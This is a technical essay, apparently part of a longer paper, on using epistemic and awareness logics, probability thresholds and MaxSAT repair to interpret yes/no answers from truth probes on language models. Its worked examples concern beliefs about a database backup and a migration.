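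An example adapted from Stalnaker shows that someone can be ignorant of one sentence but not of another that is logically equivalent to it. William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be the sentence "England can avoid a war with France" and q the sentence "England can avoid a nuclear war with France". Then p and p∧(q∨¬q) are true in exactly the same worlds, but the king was ignorant only of the second.

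Kubyshkina and Petrolo add that he might well have accepted q∨¬q if someone had presented it to him, but he was unable to begin an inquiry that would lead to it. This is a serious problem for the query, because a probe always presents the sentence to the model. A reader who has never heard of Staakess or Marbate can accept "either Staakess is in Marbate or it is not" from its grammar alone. A yes for q∨¬q may therefore show only that the model recognises the form of a logical truth, not that it is familiar with the topic.

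To control for this, a researcher can also probe sentences of the same form that contain invented names. If the probe accepts them as readily as the sentence about the migration, its acceptance of q∨¬q is not evidence of awareness. Rejection is also hard to interpret, since Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single claims handled "or" noticeably worse than "and" for half of their topics. The researcher would need to know that the probe accepts such sentences about subjects the model certainly understands.

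### Measuring awareness independently of the reports

An analyst who infers the awareness set from the same yes-or-no probe results it is supposed to explain can never be wrong. Saying that the model is unaware of q explains something only if another measurement shows that it is.

One candidate for the filter is whether the model recognises the names in a sentence. A researcher could train a classifier to distinguish names the model has met in training from invented ones, and count a sentence as outside the model's awareness if it contains an unrecognised name. Measuring how far a sentence's activations lie from those of ordinary factual sentences will not be enough, because Dies and colleagues (2025) mostly found that sentences with invented names lie closer to factual sentences than sentences about well-known fiction do. This distance seems to reflect whether a sentence is factual or fictional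 more than whether its names are familiar.

A "neither" verdict from sAwMIL, the three-way probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), is another candidate, but it could reflect either unfamiliar terms or the lack of a settled view.

| | The model has a settled view | The model has no settled view |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar terms | "The city of Riga is in Latvia" | "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" |
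| Invented terms | – | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their "neither" sentences only from the bottom row. Testing their probe on the sentence about the stars would show what the "neither" verdict measures. If the probe classes that sentence as "neither", the category probably covers uncertainty, and it cannot show that a model is unaware of anything. If the probe gives "neither" only to sentences like the one about Staakess, the verdict is closer to a measure of awareness. Even then, the probe reads the same activations as the ordinary truth probe, so a fault in them could affect both results.

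A researcher could also ask an activation oracle what the model is thinking about. A correct answer would be some evidence that the concept was active in the model. But the oracles in Karvonen et al. (2025) usually missed the secret word, so an oracle's failure to name a concept would be only weak evidence that the model was unaware of it.

Behaviour provides a further check, since a model has the concept of a restore test if it can explain what one is and what would count as evidence that one took place. If the probe still returns no for both r and ¬r, the reason is not unawareness in the sense of a missing concept.

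All these methods measure familiarity with names or concepts, so they show which atoms a model is aware of. They can help with Table A, which depends on whether the model has the concept of a restore, but they cannot support the awareness explanation of Table B, because any model that recognises the terms in p→q also recognises those in q.

An explanation of Table B needs awareness in Fagin and Halpern's computational sense, in which the agent is unaware of q because it can't work q out in time. Measuring this by asking the model about q and requiring an immediate answer would largely repeat the original query. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest a more independent measure. Their network could use a fact as the second step of an inference only if its training data had contained that fact in two-step questions. Before probing a model, an analyst who knew its training data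 could use this to predict which conclusions it would miss. Awareness would then stand for the model's ability to draw a particular inference, and the explanation would come from an account of its inferences.

### Konolige's objection

Konolige's *What Awareness Isn't* (1986) criticized the approach on similar grounds. His own deduction model explains missing beliefs by missing inference rules, whereas awareness logic starts with every consequence of the agent's beliefs and then removes most of them. According to Huang and Kwast, he traced the problem of omniscience to the use of possible worlds in the analysis of belief and suggested rethinking that use. He also considered two ways a real agent might implement an awareness set.

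If awareness is a filter, the agent computes all the logical consequences of its beliefs and discards those outside the set, perhaps because its memory is limited or because it is prejudiced. This reproduces the formal definition, but it is a strange model of limited reasoning because the agent must be logically omniscient before it discards anything. For Table B, the language model would have to derive that the migration is safe and then discard the result.

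If awareness is a "derivator", the agent reasons with a complete set of rules but abandons any line of reasoning that passes through a sentence outside the awareness set. This is more realistic, but it makes the agent's beliefs depend on the available proofs as well as on the conclusion. In Fagin and Halpern's definition, awareness restricts only the conclusion.

Kubono and Tojo use a geometry exam to show how much this matters. A student has to say whether an angle x is 30 degrees. She has learned all the theorems she needs, but she does not have the exterior angle theorem in mind, so she cannot complete the proof and cannot answer. Yet "x is 30 degrees" follows from what she implicitly knows, and the exam question has made her aware of that sentence, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows the answer. A probe puts a model in the same position, since the probe supplies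 the conclusion without the intermediate steps.

### Replies that change the definition

Huang and Kwast think possible worlds are intuitive enough to keep, and they defend awareness as a psychological notion. An agent's actual beliefs depend on its attention, prejudices and computing resources, among other things, and they see the awareness set as a way of combining these influences. This psychological reading answers the charge that awareness is unmotivated, but it makes the set harder to measure, since a sentence could be missing for any of several unrelated reasons.

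Another reply is that the filter is only one way to present the idea. Wansing (1990), in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief*, shows that every model of Levesque's logic, of general awareness or of local reasoning can be turned into a model with non-normal worlds, where the laws of logic may fail, without changing which formulas are valid in it. For Table B, we can drop the awareness set and add a second accessible world where p and p→q are true but q is not, so that explicit belief is again truth at every accessible world. But to explain why the agent doesn't believe q, we now have to explain why it considers such a world possible.

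Kubono and Tojo retain the rule that explicit knowledge requires both implicit knowledge and awareness, but deny that these are sufficient. In their logic, an agent cannot tell two worlds apart if it is aware of the same atoms in both and the worlds differ only in atoms it is unaware of. A sentence is explicit knowledge only if it is also true in the worlds that the agent confuses in this way and in the worlds it could not rule out from those worlds.

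Suppose a model implicitly knows that the restore was tested (r) and that a tested restore makes the migration safe (q). It is aware of q but not of r, so it cannot distinguish the actual world from one that differs only in that nobody tested the restore. In that other world, it could not rule out a world where the migration is unsafe. The model therefore does not explicitly know q, although it does under Fagin and Halpern's definition.

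This removes the false credit in the exam case, where the agent is unaware of a step in the reasoning. It does not help with Table B, because there the model is aware of both atoms and no hidden step separates the premises from q. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave aside such cases, which they compare to a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate. They attribute the oversight to limited computing resources. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, also rejects defining explicit belief as implicit belief with awareness, and proposes a different semantics for the distinction.

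### Awareness computed from a belief base

Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* defines awareness in terms of explicit belief, rather than the other way round. An agent explicitly believes the sentences in its belief base. Its awareness set contains exactly the atoms that occur in those sentences, and it is aware of any sentence built from those atoms. Every explicit belief is therefore an implicit belief that the agent is aware of, but the agent can be aware of an implicit belief without holding it explicitly.

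Lorini and Song's counterexample to the converse has the same form as Table B. An agent that has stored only p and p→q believes q implicitly, and it is aware of q because q occurs in the conditional. But it does not believe q explicitly because, as they explain, it has not yet made the inference. Table B is therefore compatible with atom-generated awareness, provided that explicit belief requires more than implicit belief plus awareness.

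This answers Konolige's complaint about motivation, because the awareness set now comes from something the agent already has. But the belief base, rather than awareness, now explains why q is missing from the agent's explicit beliefs, as it did in Lorini's logic without awareness.

The query q∨¬q also becomes a less useful test of awareness. A yes still shows that the agent is aware of q, but a no doesn't show that it is unaware of q. For example, an agent with the base {p, p→q} is aware of q but doesn't explicitly believe q∨¬q, because it hasn't stored that sentence.

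Lorini and Song accept that, in their logic, an agent cannot think about something without an explicit belief that mentions it. For Table A, the base {p} makes the model unaware of both the migration's safety and the restore test. To represent a model that has considered both and has no opinion, the analyst must add sentences such as q∨¬q and r∨¬r to its base. Lorini and Song add sentences of this form in a proof to enlarge an agent's awareness without changing what it considers possible.

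Awareness can also change when the base does. If the agent in Table B deletes the conditional and has no other sentence about the migration's safety, it becomes unaware of q. But a person who stops believing that a backup makes a migration safe normally still understands the question of whether it is safe, and the same is probably true of a language model that has just read the question. Lorini and Song describe their awareness as the vocabulary relevant to the agent in its current situation. Losing q is less odd on that reading, but the awareness set then no longer records which concepts the model has.

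## Scores, thresholds and probe errors

The logics described so far explain Table B by features of the agent, such as a missing inference rule or a sentence it has not stored. But even if the agent reasons perfectly, closure can also fail when the analyst uses a threshold to turn the probe's scores into answers.

### How a threshold breaks closure

Suppose the scores obey all the laws of probability and the threshold is 0.9. The agent gives p (the database has been backed up) and r (the restore was tested) a probability of 0.92 each and treats them as independent. The probability of p∧r is then 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.846. Both p and r get a yes but p∧r gets a no, so no Kripke structure fits these answers. If the agent is instead certain that nobody can test a restore without a backup, p∧r is exactly as probable as r and also gets a yes.

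Table B can arise in the same way. Let the agent divide its probability among three valuations of p and q (the migration is safe to run):

| p | q | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.84 |
| true | false | 0.08 |
| false | false | 0.08 |

The probability of p is 0.92. The conditional p→q is false only in the second row, so its probability is also 0.92. The probability of q is 0.84 and that of ¬q is 0.16. At a threshold of 0.9, these probabilities give the four answers in Table B.

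An analyst who has kept the scores can check whether a threshold effect could explain the result. If p and p→q each have a 0.08 probability of being false, then q has a probability of at least 0.84, because q can be false only when at least one of them is. A score of 0.87 for q is therefore compatible with a threshold effect, but a score of 0.4 is not. In general, a conclusion that follows from n premises, each with probability at least 1 − ε, has probability at least 1 − nε.

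A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as the premise, so it gets a yes whenever the premise does. Coherent probabilities therefore never give a yes for p∧q and a no for p. As before, they also rule out Table C at any threshold above 0.5.

Philosophers know the problem from two paradoxes. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 believes of each ticket that it will lose. The agent also believes that one ticket will win, so its 1,001 beliefs are inconsistent. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same problem in a large enough lottery. In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author believes each statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake,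 and both attitudes seem reasonable.

One response is to keep the threshold and give up closure under conjunction. Hannes Leitgeb, whose stability theory Dies and colleagues cite, keeps closure and lets the threshold depend on the agent's probabilities. A set of worlds is stable if its probability stays above one half when the agent learns anything compatible with the set, and the agent believes whatever is true in every world of some stable set. In the table above, the first row alone is stable, so the agent can believe q as well as p and p→q, which amounts to a threshold of 0.84. The first two rows together are not stable, because learning ¬q would leave the second and third rows equally probable. In the lottery, only the set of all worlds is stable, so the agent doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. However, the theory needs the full probability distribution, which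 a short list of scores doesn't supply.

### Whether probe scores are probabilities

All this assumes that a score of 0.92 means a probability of 0.92. Researchers test part of this assumption by measuring calibration, usually with expected calibration error. Bao and colleagues calculate it by sorting a probe's scores into ten equal groups, comparing the average score in each group with the share of its sentences that are true, and averaging the ten gaps.

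In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured the calibration of truth probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had another language model rewrite the pairs in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. They trained the probes on the textbook versions. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes correctly classified 64 to 74 per cent of new items in the textbook style.

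The calibration error averaged 0.341 over the sixteen combinations of model and style, whereas a well-calibrated classifier usually stays below 0.05. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, reduced the average to 0.135, but fifteen of the sixteen combinations stayed above 0.05. Isotonic regression, which fits a more flexible step function, reduced the average only to 0.234, probably because there was too little data to fit it well. For one model, the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, depending on the style. An analyst who set a threshold on textbook prose and then probed clinical notes could get a very different report table from the same model.

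With errors of this size, an analyst can conclude nothing from the difference between 0.846 and 0.9. Some linear probes are better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.010 or less, in a small-scale analysis, for probes that detect whether a machine wrote a text. The larger errors may therefore come from the task or the training data. Mishra and colleagues trained each probe on only 800 statements.

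Good calibration would not be enough either. A probe that gives every sentence 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the sentences are true, but its scores don't distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. Bao and colleagues also use the Brier score, which does detect this problem. It is the average squared difference between each score and the sentence's truth value (1 or 0), and this probe gets 0.25, the same as chance. Calibration also doesn't measure whether the scores for a sentence and its negation add up to one. Like a probe's training labels, it depends on whether sentences are true rather than whether the model believes them.

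Platt scaling alone cannot repair a failing table. It applies the same increasing function to every score, so the sentences keep the same order, and any table it produces at one threshold could already be produced from the original scores at another.

### Wrong answers

Even with a good threshold, the probe will sometimes give a yes for a sentence the model does not believe or a no for one it does. If each answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability that all answers are correct is about 60 per cent for ten answers and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, for a hundred. A long table that no Kripke structure fits is therefore weak evidence that the model's beliefs are not closed. A table that a structure does fit may also contain errors. For example, a structure still fits Table A if we change its no for r to a yes.

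Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A probe that tends to reject sentences containing "not", as the probes of Mishra and colleagues did, will make the same mistake many times in one table.

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* offers a way to treat unreliable answers as evidence. In its simplest example, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. His algorithm tosses the coin once and answers "Yes, it is double-headed" if it lands heads. The weight that an answer gives to a hypothesis h, when the only alternative is that h is false, is

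w(answer, h) = P(answer | h) / [P(answer | h) + P(answer | not h)]

A double-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does half the time, so heads has a weight of 1 / (1 + ½), or 2/3, in favour of the double-headed coin. The probability that the coin is double-headed can differ from this weight because it also depends on how common such coins are.

The same point applies to probes. Suppose a probe returns a positive result for 95 per cent of the sentences a model believes and 5 per cent of the others, so that a positive result has a weight of 0.95. If the model believes 100 of 1,000 candidate sentences, the probe will return positive results for about 95 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Only about 68 per cent of its positive results will be correct.

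Sometimes the error rate depends on details that the agent does not know. The paper's second example is a robot that checks whether a wall is within ten units, using a distance sensor that is sometimes off by one unit. The chance of a wrong answer depends on how far away the wall is, so the weight of a yes ranges from 3/4 to 1. An analyst whose probe handles some kinds of sentence worse than others could likewise report a range of weights.

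Bob can also toss his coin again, and ten heads in a row have a weight of about 0.999 in favour of the double-headed coin. But running a probe again on the same activation returns the same score. To get new evidence, the analyst has to change the wording or context, and the new answers may contain the same errors.

### Repairing a table

If an analyst has reason to think that the model's beliefs are closed and the probe is at fault, the natural repair is to flip the fewest answers needed for a Kripke structure to fit. As already mentioned, Table B can be repaired by flipping any one of its answers for p, p→q or q. Changing ¬q to yes does not help, because p, p→q and ¬q are inconsistent. In KD45, Table C can be repaired by changing either p or ¬p to no. K45 also allows changing q to yes, because the answers then fit an agent with no accessible worlds.

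Counting flips cannot choose among Table B's three repairs, but scores can. A yes from a score of 0.91 is less secure than one from a score of 0.99 when the threshold is 0.9. If the analyst can estimate the probability e that each answer is wrong, and errors are independent, the most probable repair is the one with the lowest total cost, where flipping an answer costs ln[(1 − e)/e]. Some invented error rates for Table B show how this works:

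| Repair | Chance that the answer is wrong | Cost | Probability of this repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| p becomes no | 0.02 | 3.9 | 5% |
| p→q becomes no | 0.20 | 1.4 | 66% |
| q becomes yes | 0.10 | 2.2 | 29% |

The last column assumes that one of these three repairs is right and that all three were equally probable before the probe ran. Rejecting the conditional is the repair most likely to be right, but it would still be wrong about a third of the time.

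For longer tables, the analyst can use a program to solve the problem. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes the general form of the problem, weighted partial MaxSAT. Every solution must satisfy all the hard constraints. A solution may break soft constraints, but the weight of each one it breaks is added to its penalty. The program looks for the solution with the smallest total penalty.

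To use this for a report table, give each row i a variable bᵢ, meaning "the agent believes φᵢ", and a world wᵢ with its own copy of the atoms. The hard constraints are:

1. If bᵢ is true, φᵢ is true at every one of these worlds.
2. If bᵢ is false, φᵢ is false at wᵢ.

Each of the probe's answers is a soft constraint, weighted by the penalty for flipping it. Table B has four rows and two atoms, so the encoding needs four belief variables and eight atom variables. The solution contains both the repaired table and a Kripke structure that fits it. Weighted MaxSAT is NP-hard (*Machine Knowledge*, 2020), so a long table may need an approximate method.

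### Repair in language models

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, applied this kind of repair to a question-answering model. They asked it whether simple sentences about 85 animals and plants were true, and supplied 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The solver could overrule the model's answers, which were weighted by the model's confidence. After all the questions, the answers satisfied 96.0 per cent of the applicable constraints, up from 72.5 per cent. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

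The repairs worked partly because most of the errors were false positives. The model answered yes to almost every true sentence, but also to many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". The solver also introduced new errors. For example, the model's answer that a rat is not a cat was correct, but several weak constraints about tails and catching mice together outweighed it.

In *BeliefBank*, "false" means that the system believes the negation, so the repaired answers describe a single world. Under this reading, the "no" answers for q and ¬q in Table A would contradict each other, although a Kripke structure fits them.

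Later systems varied the method. The system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) flips beliefs to reduce conflicts, then discards any rule that still conflicts with them. The one in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) weights each formula a language model writes by how certain the model was when writing it, and keeps the consistent subset with the largest total weight. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes checking consistency after every answer and using a set of conflicting statements to guide the repair.

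All of these systems work with a model's answers, and most aim to make them more accurate or consistent, while an analyst may instead want to know what the model believes. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one. Removing the second answer makes the set of sentences more accurate, but possibly makes it a less accurate description of the model. *BeliefBank* avoids this problem by attributing the repaired beliefs to the whole system, including the solver.

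*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) compares consistency constraints to parity checks, the extra bits that reveal errors in transmitted data. The comparison suggests that additional queries could help locate probe errors. If the model's beliefs are closed, Table B contains an error, but the table doesn't show which answer is wrong. Suppose the analyst also probes p∧q. If the answer is yes, the only single change that repairs the table is changing q to a yes. If the answer is no, the only single changes that repair it are changing p or p→q to a no.

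### A logic for the scores themselves

A threshold can also hide a conflict between scores. Suppose the probe gives p a score of 0.7 and ¬p a score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, p gets a yes and ¬p gets a no, so a Kripke structure can fit these answers. But no probability distribution over ordinary worlds fits the scores. Exactly one of p and ¬p is true at each world, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and these scores add up to 1.2.

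Halpern and Pucella investigate which logics can represent such numbers. They put a probability distribution on the worlds an agent considers possible, and define the likelihood of a sentence as the total weight of the worlds where it is true. In an awareness structure, the awareness set limits what the agent explicitly knows, but the likelihood still counts every world. They prove that all the usual axioms of probability therefore remain valid:

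- A logical truth has a likelihood of 1.
- The likelihood of ¬φ is 1 minus that of φ.
- The likelihoods of φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ add up to that of φ.

No awareness set can make the scores 0.7 and 0.5 fit. A distribution over the states that Lorini's semantics computes from a belief base cannot either, because the laws of logic hold at all of those states. In a deduction model, an analyst could write a score next to each stored sentence, but the rules would not use it.

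An impossible world, like the non-normal worlds in Wansing's framework, need not obey the laws of logic. The modeller lists the sentences that are true there, and the list may include both p and ¬p, or neither. One such world is enough for the two scores:

| World | True there | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | p | 0.5 |
| ordinary | ¬p | 0.3 |
| impossible | p and ¬p | 0.2 |

The likelihood of p is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the likelihood of ¬p is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The weights of the worlds still add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that, with impossible worlds, the only constraint on likelihoods taken by themselves is that each lies between 0 and 1.

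Such a fit is no evidence about the model, because their proof constructs one for any list of scores. The proof orders the sentences by likelihood and builds a series of worlds, each containing fewer sentences than the last. For our two scores, it gives a weight of 0.5 to a world with both p and ¬p, 0.2 to one with only p, and 0.3 to one with neither. These worlds are the belief sets that the analyst would get at different thresholds. The analyst would accept both sentences at thresholds up to 0.5, only p at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, and neither at higher ones. Each world's weight is the width of its range of thresholds.

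The smallest possible weight on impossible worlds is more informative because it measures how far the scores are from a coherent probability. For these scores it is 0.2, the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. Given the calibration errors that Mishra and colleagues found, an excess of 0.2 could easily come from the probe, so the analyst should recalibrate the scores before looking for contradictions in the model.

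Limited reasoning ability is a better reason to use impossible worlds than badly behaved scores are. In standard arithmetic, the probability that a given large number is prime is either 1 or 0, but someone who cannot work out the answer may reasonably choose a probability in between. Halpern and Pucella represent this uncertainty with two worlds, one where the number is prime and one where it is not, although one of them is impossible. They suggest that modellers describe the worlds by a condition and discard only those that a simple test shows to be impossible. An agent with more time could apply a stronger test and discard more.

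They also describe how rules can generate contradictory worlds. Suppose one rule allows female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty to play. A woman who is both a student and a member of faculty then both may and may not play. A language model could follow similar rules about backups, accepting p if a log contains the line "backup completed" and ¬p if the log records a failed checksum. If the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to finding only the first, 30 per cent to finding only the second and 20 per cent to finding both, the weights are those in the table above.

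Such an account predicts how often the two sentences get a yes together. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and measures how consistent its answers are across contexts. An analyst could similarly probe p and ¬p in many contexts and record how often each gets a yes and how often both do. If p gets a yes in 70 per cent of contexts and ¬p in 50 per cent, both must get a yes in at least 20 per cent and at most 50 per cent. A joint rate of 20 per cent would support the distribution with a single impossible world, and 50 per cent would support the one from the proof.

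## What distinguishes the logics when all fit the same reports

An analyst using impossible worlds can fit any list of scores or yes/no answers. Three other kinds of structure can also fit any list of yes/no answers. Halpern and Pucella state the yes/no result as a theorem, which they credit to Wansing and to Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. For any finite set F of formulas and any consistent set G of non-modal formulas, each of the four kinds includes a structure with a world where the agent believes exactly the formulas in F and every formula in G is true.

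F is the belief set and G describes the facts. For Table B, F is {p, p→q}. If the engineers later discover that p is false (the backup never ran), G can be {¬p}.

### The one-world construction

The proof starts with a single real world, w, whose valuation makes G true. The analyst then copies F into whichever part of the structure determines belief.

| Kind of structure | The agent believes φ at w if | How to make it believe exactly F |
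|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | φ is on a list attached to w | put F on the list |
| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to φ | use an algorithm that answers "Yes" only to formulas in F |
| Awareness | φ is true at every accessible world and is in the awareness set | have no accessible worlds, and make F the awareness set |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true at every accessible world, possible or not | have one accessible world, an impossible one where only F is true |

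The awareness construction that fitted Table C earlier depends on having no accessible worlds, so that the awareness set alone determines what the agent believes. Adding accessible worlds to a syntactic or algorithmic structure does not change what the agent believes.

### Why a fit is no evidence

Halpern and Pucella also prove that no laws of belief hold in these structures. A formula is valid in them only if it stays valid when we treat each "the agent believes φ" as an unrelated atom, so "If the agent believes p∧q, it believes p" is not valid. Introspection fails too, even though the accessible worlds satisfy the conditions for K45. If F is empty, for example, the agent does not believe p and does not believe that it lacks this belief.

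The answers an analyst already has therefore never determine the next one. Suppose the analyst has a thousand answers and is about to probe a new formula φ. A structure in which the agent believes only the formulas marked yes so far fits all thousand answers, and so does one in which it also believes φ. An unrestricted structure could fit a table of random answers just as easily, so its fit to Tables A, B and C is no evidence about the model.

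Kaplan and Schubert make a related complaint about logics of explicit belief. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but many logics that avoid omniscience cannot predict this.

### Requiring an accessible world

KD45 requires at least one accessible world, which restricts what an agent with an awareness set can believe. Halpern and Pucella call a set of formulas downward closed if it meets four conditions:

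1. If it contains φ∧ψ, it contains both φ and ψ.
2. If it contains ¬¬φ, it contains φ.
3. If it contains ¬(φ∧ψ), it contains ¬φ or ¬ψ.
4. If it contains Bφ, it contains φ.

They prove that a KD45 agent with an awareness set can believe exactly the formulas in a set F if and only if F is contained in some consistent, downward-closed set. This larger set consists of formulas that are true at an accessible world, where all the agent's beliefs must be true. F itself need not be downward closed, because an agent can believe p∧q without believing p if p is not in its awareness set.

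For non-modal formulas, the requirement amounts to consistency, which only Table C lacks. Condition 4 matters only for nested beliefs. The agent cannot believe both ¬p and "I believe p", because the larger set would then contain both p and ¬p. But it can believe "I believe p" without believing p. Impossible-worlds structures don't allow this if at least one ordinary world is accessible. A yes for "the model believes that the database has been backed up" and a no for "the database has been backed up" would therefore fit awareness logic but not impossible-worlds structures of this kind.

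The KD45 requirement for awareness structures only rules out certain combinations of yeses, so it can predict a no but never a yes. Given the two yeses in Table B, it correctly predicts the no for ¬q (the migration is not safe to run), but it makes no prediction about q.

### What the restricted logics predict

A Kripke structure predicts a yes for everything that follows from the yes formulas, as well as for every logical truth on any subject.

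If the analyst fixes the rules of a deduction model in advance, the model predicts a yes for every formula that follows from the yes formulas under those rules. It predicts a no only if the analyst also assumes that the agent has stored nothing beyond the yes formulas.

Atom-generated awareness predicts closure within a vocabulary, so after the yes for p→q in Table B, it predicts a yes for q∨¬q. If the probe returns a no for r∨¬r, where r is "the restore was tested", the logic predicts a no for every sentence that mentions r, including p∨r, even if the agent believes p.

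Lorini and Song show how to translate atom-generated awareness into their own logic, and their logic into general awareness, with only a polynomial increase in formula length. So general awareness can reproduce more restrictive logics, but an analyst who drops the restrictions loses the predictions that come from them.

Economists face the same problem with flexible models of behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure a model's restrictiveness by how poorly it fits synthetic data, so a model that fits almost any such data is unrestrictive. They prefer models that rule out more patterns but still capture those in the real data.

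We can apply a small version of this measure to Table B. Its four formulas (p, p→q, q and ¬q) have 16 possible combinations of yes/no answers, and we can count how many each logic fits.

| Logic | Answer patterns it fits, out of 16 | Fits Table B? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic structures | 16 | yes |
| Deduction model with modus ponens as its only rule | 14 | no |
| General awareness, at least one accessible world | 11 | yes |
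| Atom-generated awareness, at least one accessible world | 9 | no |
| Kripke structures (KD45) | 8 | no |

Counting a model's parameters would be less reliable, because one rule can be as flexible as an infinite list of rules. Kaplan and Schubert point out that if any computable test of whether premises justify a conclusion counts as a rule, a single rule can reproduce any belief machine that satisfies repetition and commutativity and never rejects an input.

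### A test on held-out answers

To compare the logics' predictions, an analyst can fit each logic to some of the answers and see how well it predicts the others. Suppose the analyst adds two sentences to Table B: u, "the maintenance window is open", and u→v, "if the maintenance window is open, users have been logged out". The probe returns yes for both. The analyst fits five models to these six answers and holds back five more answers to test them.

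Neither the Kripke structure nor atom-generated awareness can fit the "no" for q, so the analyst treats that answer as a probe error and gives the awareness model the vocabulary p, q, u and v. The base of the deduction model is the set of formulas that got a "yes", and its rules can only form conjunctions and take them apart. A fourth model has the same base but no rules, like explicit belief in Lorini's logic. The general awareness model must have at least one accessible world and is otherwise unrestricted.

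| Held-out formula | Kripke structure | Atom-generated awareness | Deduction model | Stored sentences only | General awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬p | no | no | no | no | no |
| p∧u | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| v | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| q∨¬q | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| r∨¬r | yes | no | no | no | – |

To score the models, we can give each prediction a probability of 0.9 and each dash a probability of 0.5. The penalty for each answer, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A correct prediction adds about 0.15 bits, a wrong one 3.32, and a dash 1. The next table gives the totals for two invented sets of results. In both sets, the probe returns no for ¬p and r∨¬r and yes for p∧u. For v and q∨¬q, it returns no in the first set and yes in the second.

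| Model | v and q∨¬q rejected | v and q∨¬q accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke structure | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Atom-generated awareness | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Deduction model | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Stored sentences only | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| General awareness | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If the probe rejects v, the failure in Table B has recurred with different premises, and a missing inference rule becomes a better explanation. If it accepts v, its rejection of q looks more like an isolated error. Either way, five answers are too few to settle the question. In the first column, the deduction model leads general awareness by odds of about 10 to 1, and a single wrong prediction would almost cancel that lead.

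The test also needs a penalty for choices the analyst makes after seeing the held-out answers. Ten optional inference rules give 1,024 possible rule sets, so picking the best one afterwards should add log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, far more than the deduction model gained here. Choosing an awareness set afterwards involves one choice per formula, so matching five answers adds 5 bits, the same as guessing them by coin toss. Choices based only on the first six answers need no extra penalty, because a bad choice will already lead to poor predictions.

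The analyst's choice of which answers to hold back also matters. If p∧u is used for fitting, predicting a held-back u∧p shows very little. It is better to hold back whole inferences with new premises, as in the test on v.

### Changing one stored sentence

Held-out queries can't distinguish bases with the same consequences, such as {p, p→q}, {p, q} and {p∧q}, but removing a sentence can. Suppose the "no" answer for q in Table B was an error and the probe measures implicit belief. Suppose also that the backup later turns out to be corrupt, and an engineer removes whichever stored sentence supported p.

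| Base before | Base after | p | p→q | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, p→q | p→q | no | yes | no |
| p, q | q | no | yes | yes |
| p∧q | empty | no | no | no |

If the probe instead measures explicit belief and Table B is correct as it stands, removing p from {p, p→q} changes only the answer for p. A Kripke structure yields no prediction because it contains no stored sentence to remove. To get one, the analyst would have to specify which worlds without a backup become accessible.

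With a real language model, the engineer also has to check that the edit worked as intended. The editing experiments described earlier often left a fact's consequences unchanged, so if q does not change, the model may store q as a separate sentence or may have failed to make the inference.

Changing what the model reads avoids some of these problems. Booth and Nittka's *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* shows how to infer an agent's epistemic state from its responses to a series of inputs. The data are the inputs and some of the sentences that the agent did and did not believe after each one.

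Booth and Nittka assume that the agent keeps its inputs in order and has a core belief that it never gives up. To form its beliefs, the agent starts with the core and goes through the inputs from newest to oldest, adding each one that is consistent with what it has collected so far. It believes the result and everything that follows from it. Their algorithm searches for an initial state that explains the data and ascribes as few beliefs to the agent as possible.

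Suppose an agent receives p and then believes q. The algorithm infers that the agent already believed p→q. If the agent next receives ¬p, the algorithm predicts that it will stop believing q, since p was its only reason for q. If it receives ¬(p∧q) instead, it should keep p and conclude ¬q, because it learned p more recently than p→q. An agent that had believed q from the start would also believe q after receiving p, but would still believe it after receiving ¬p.

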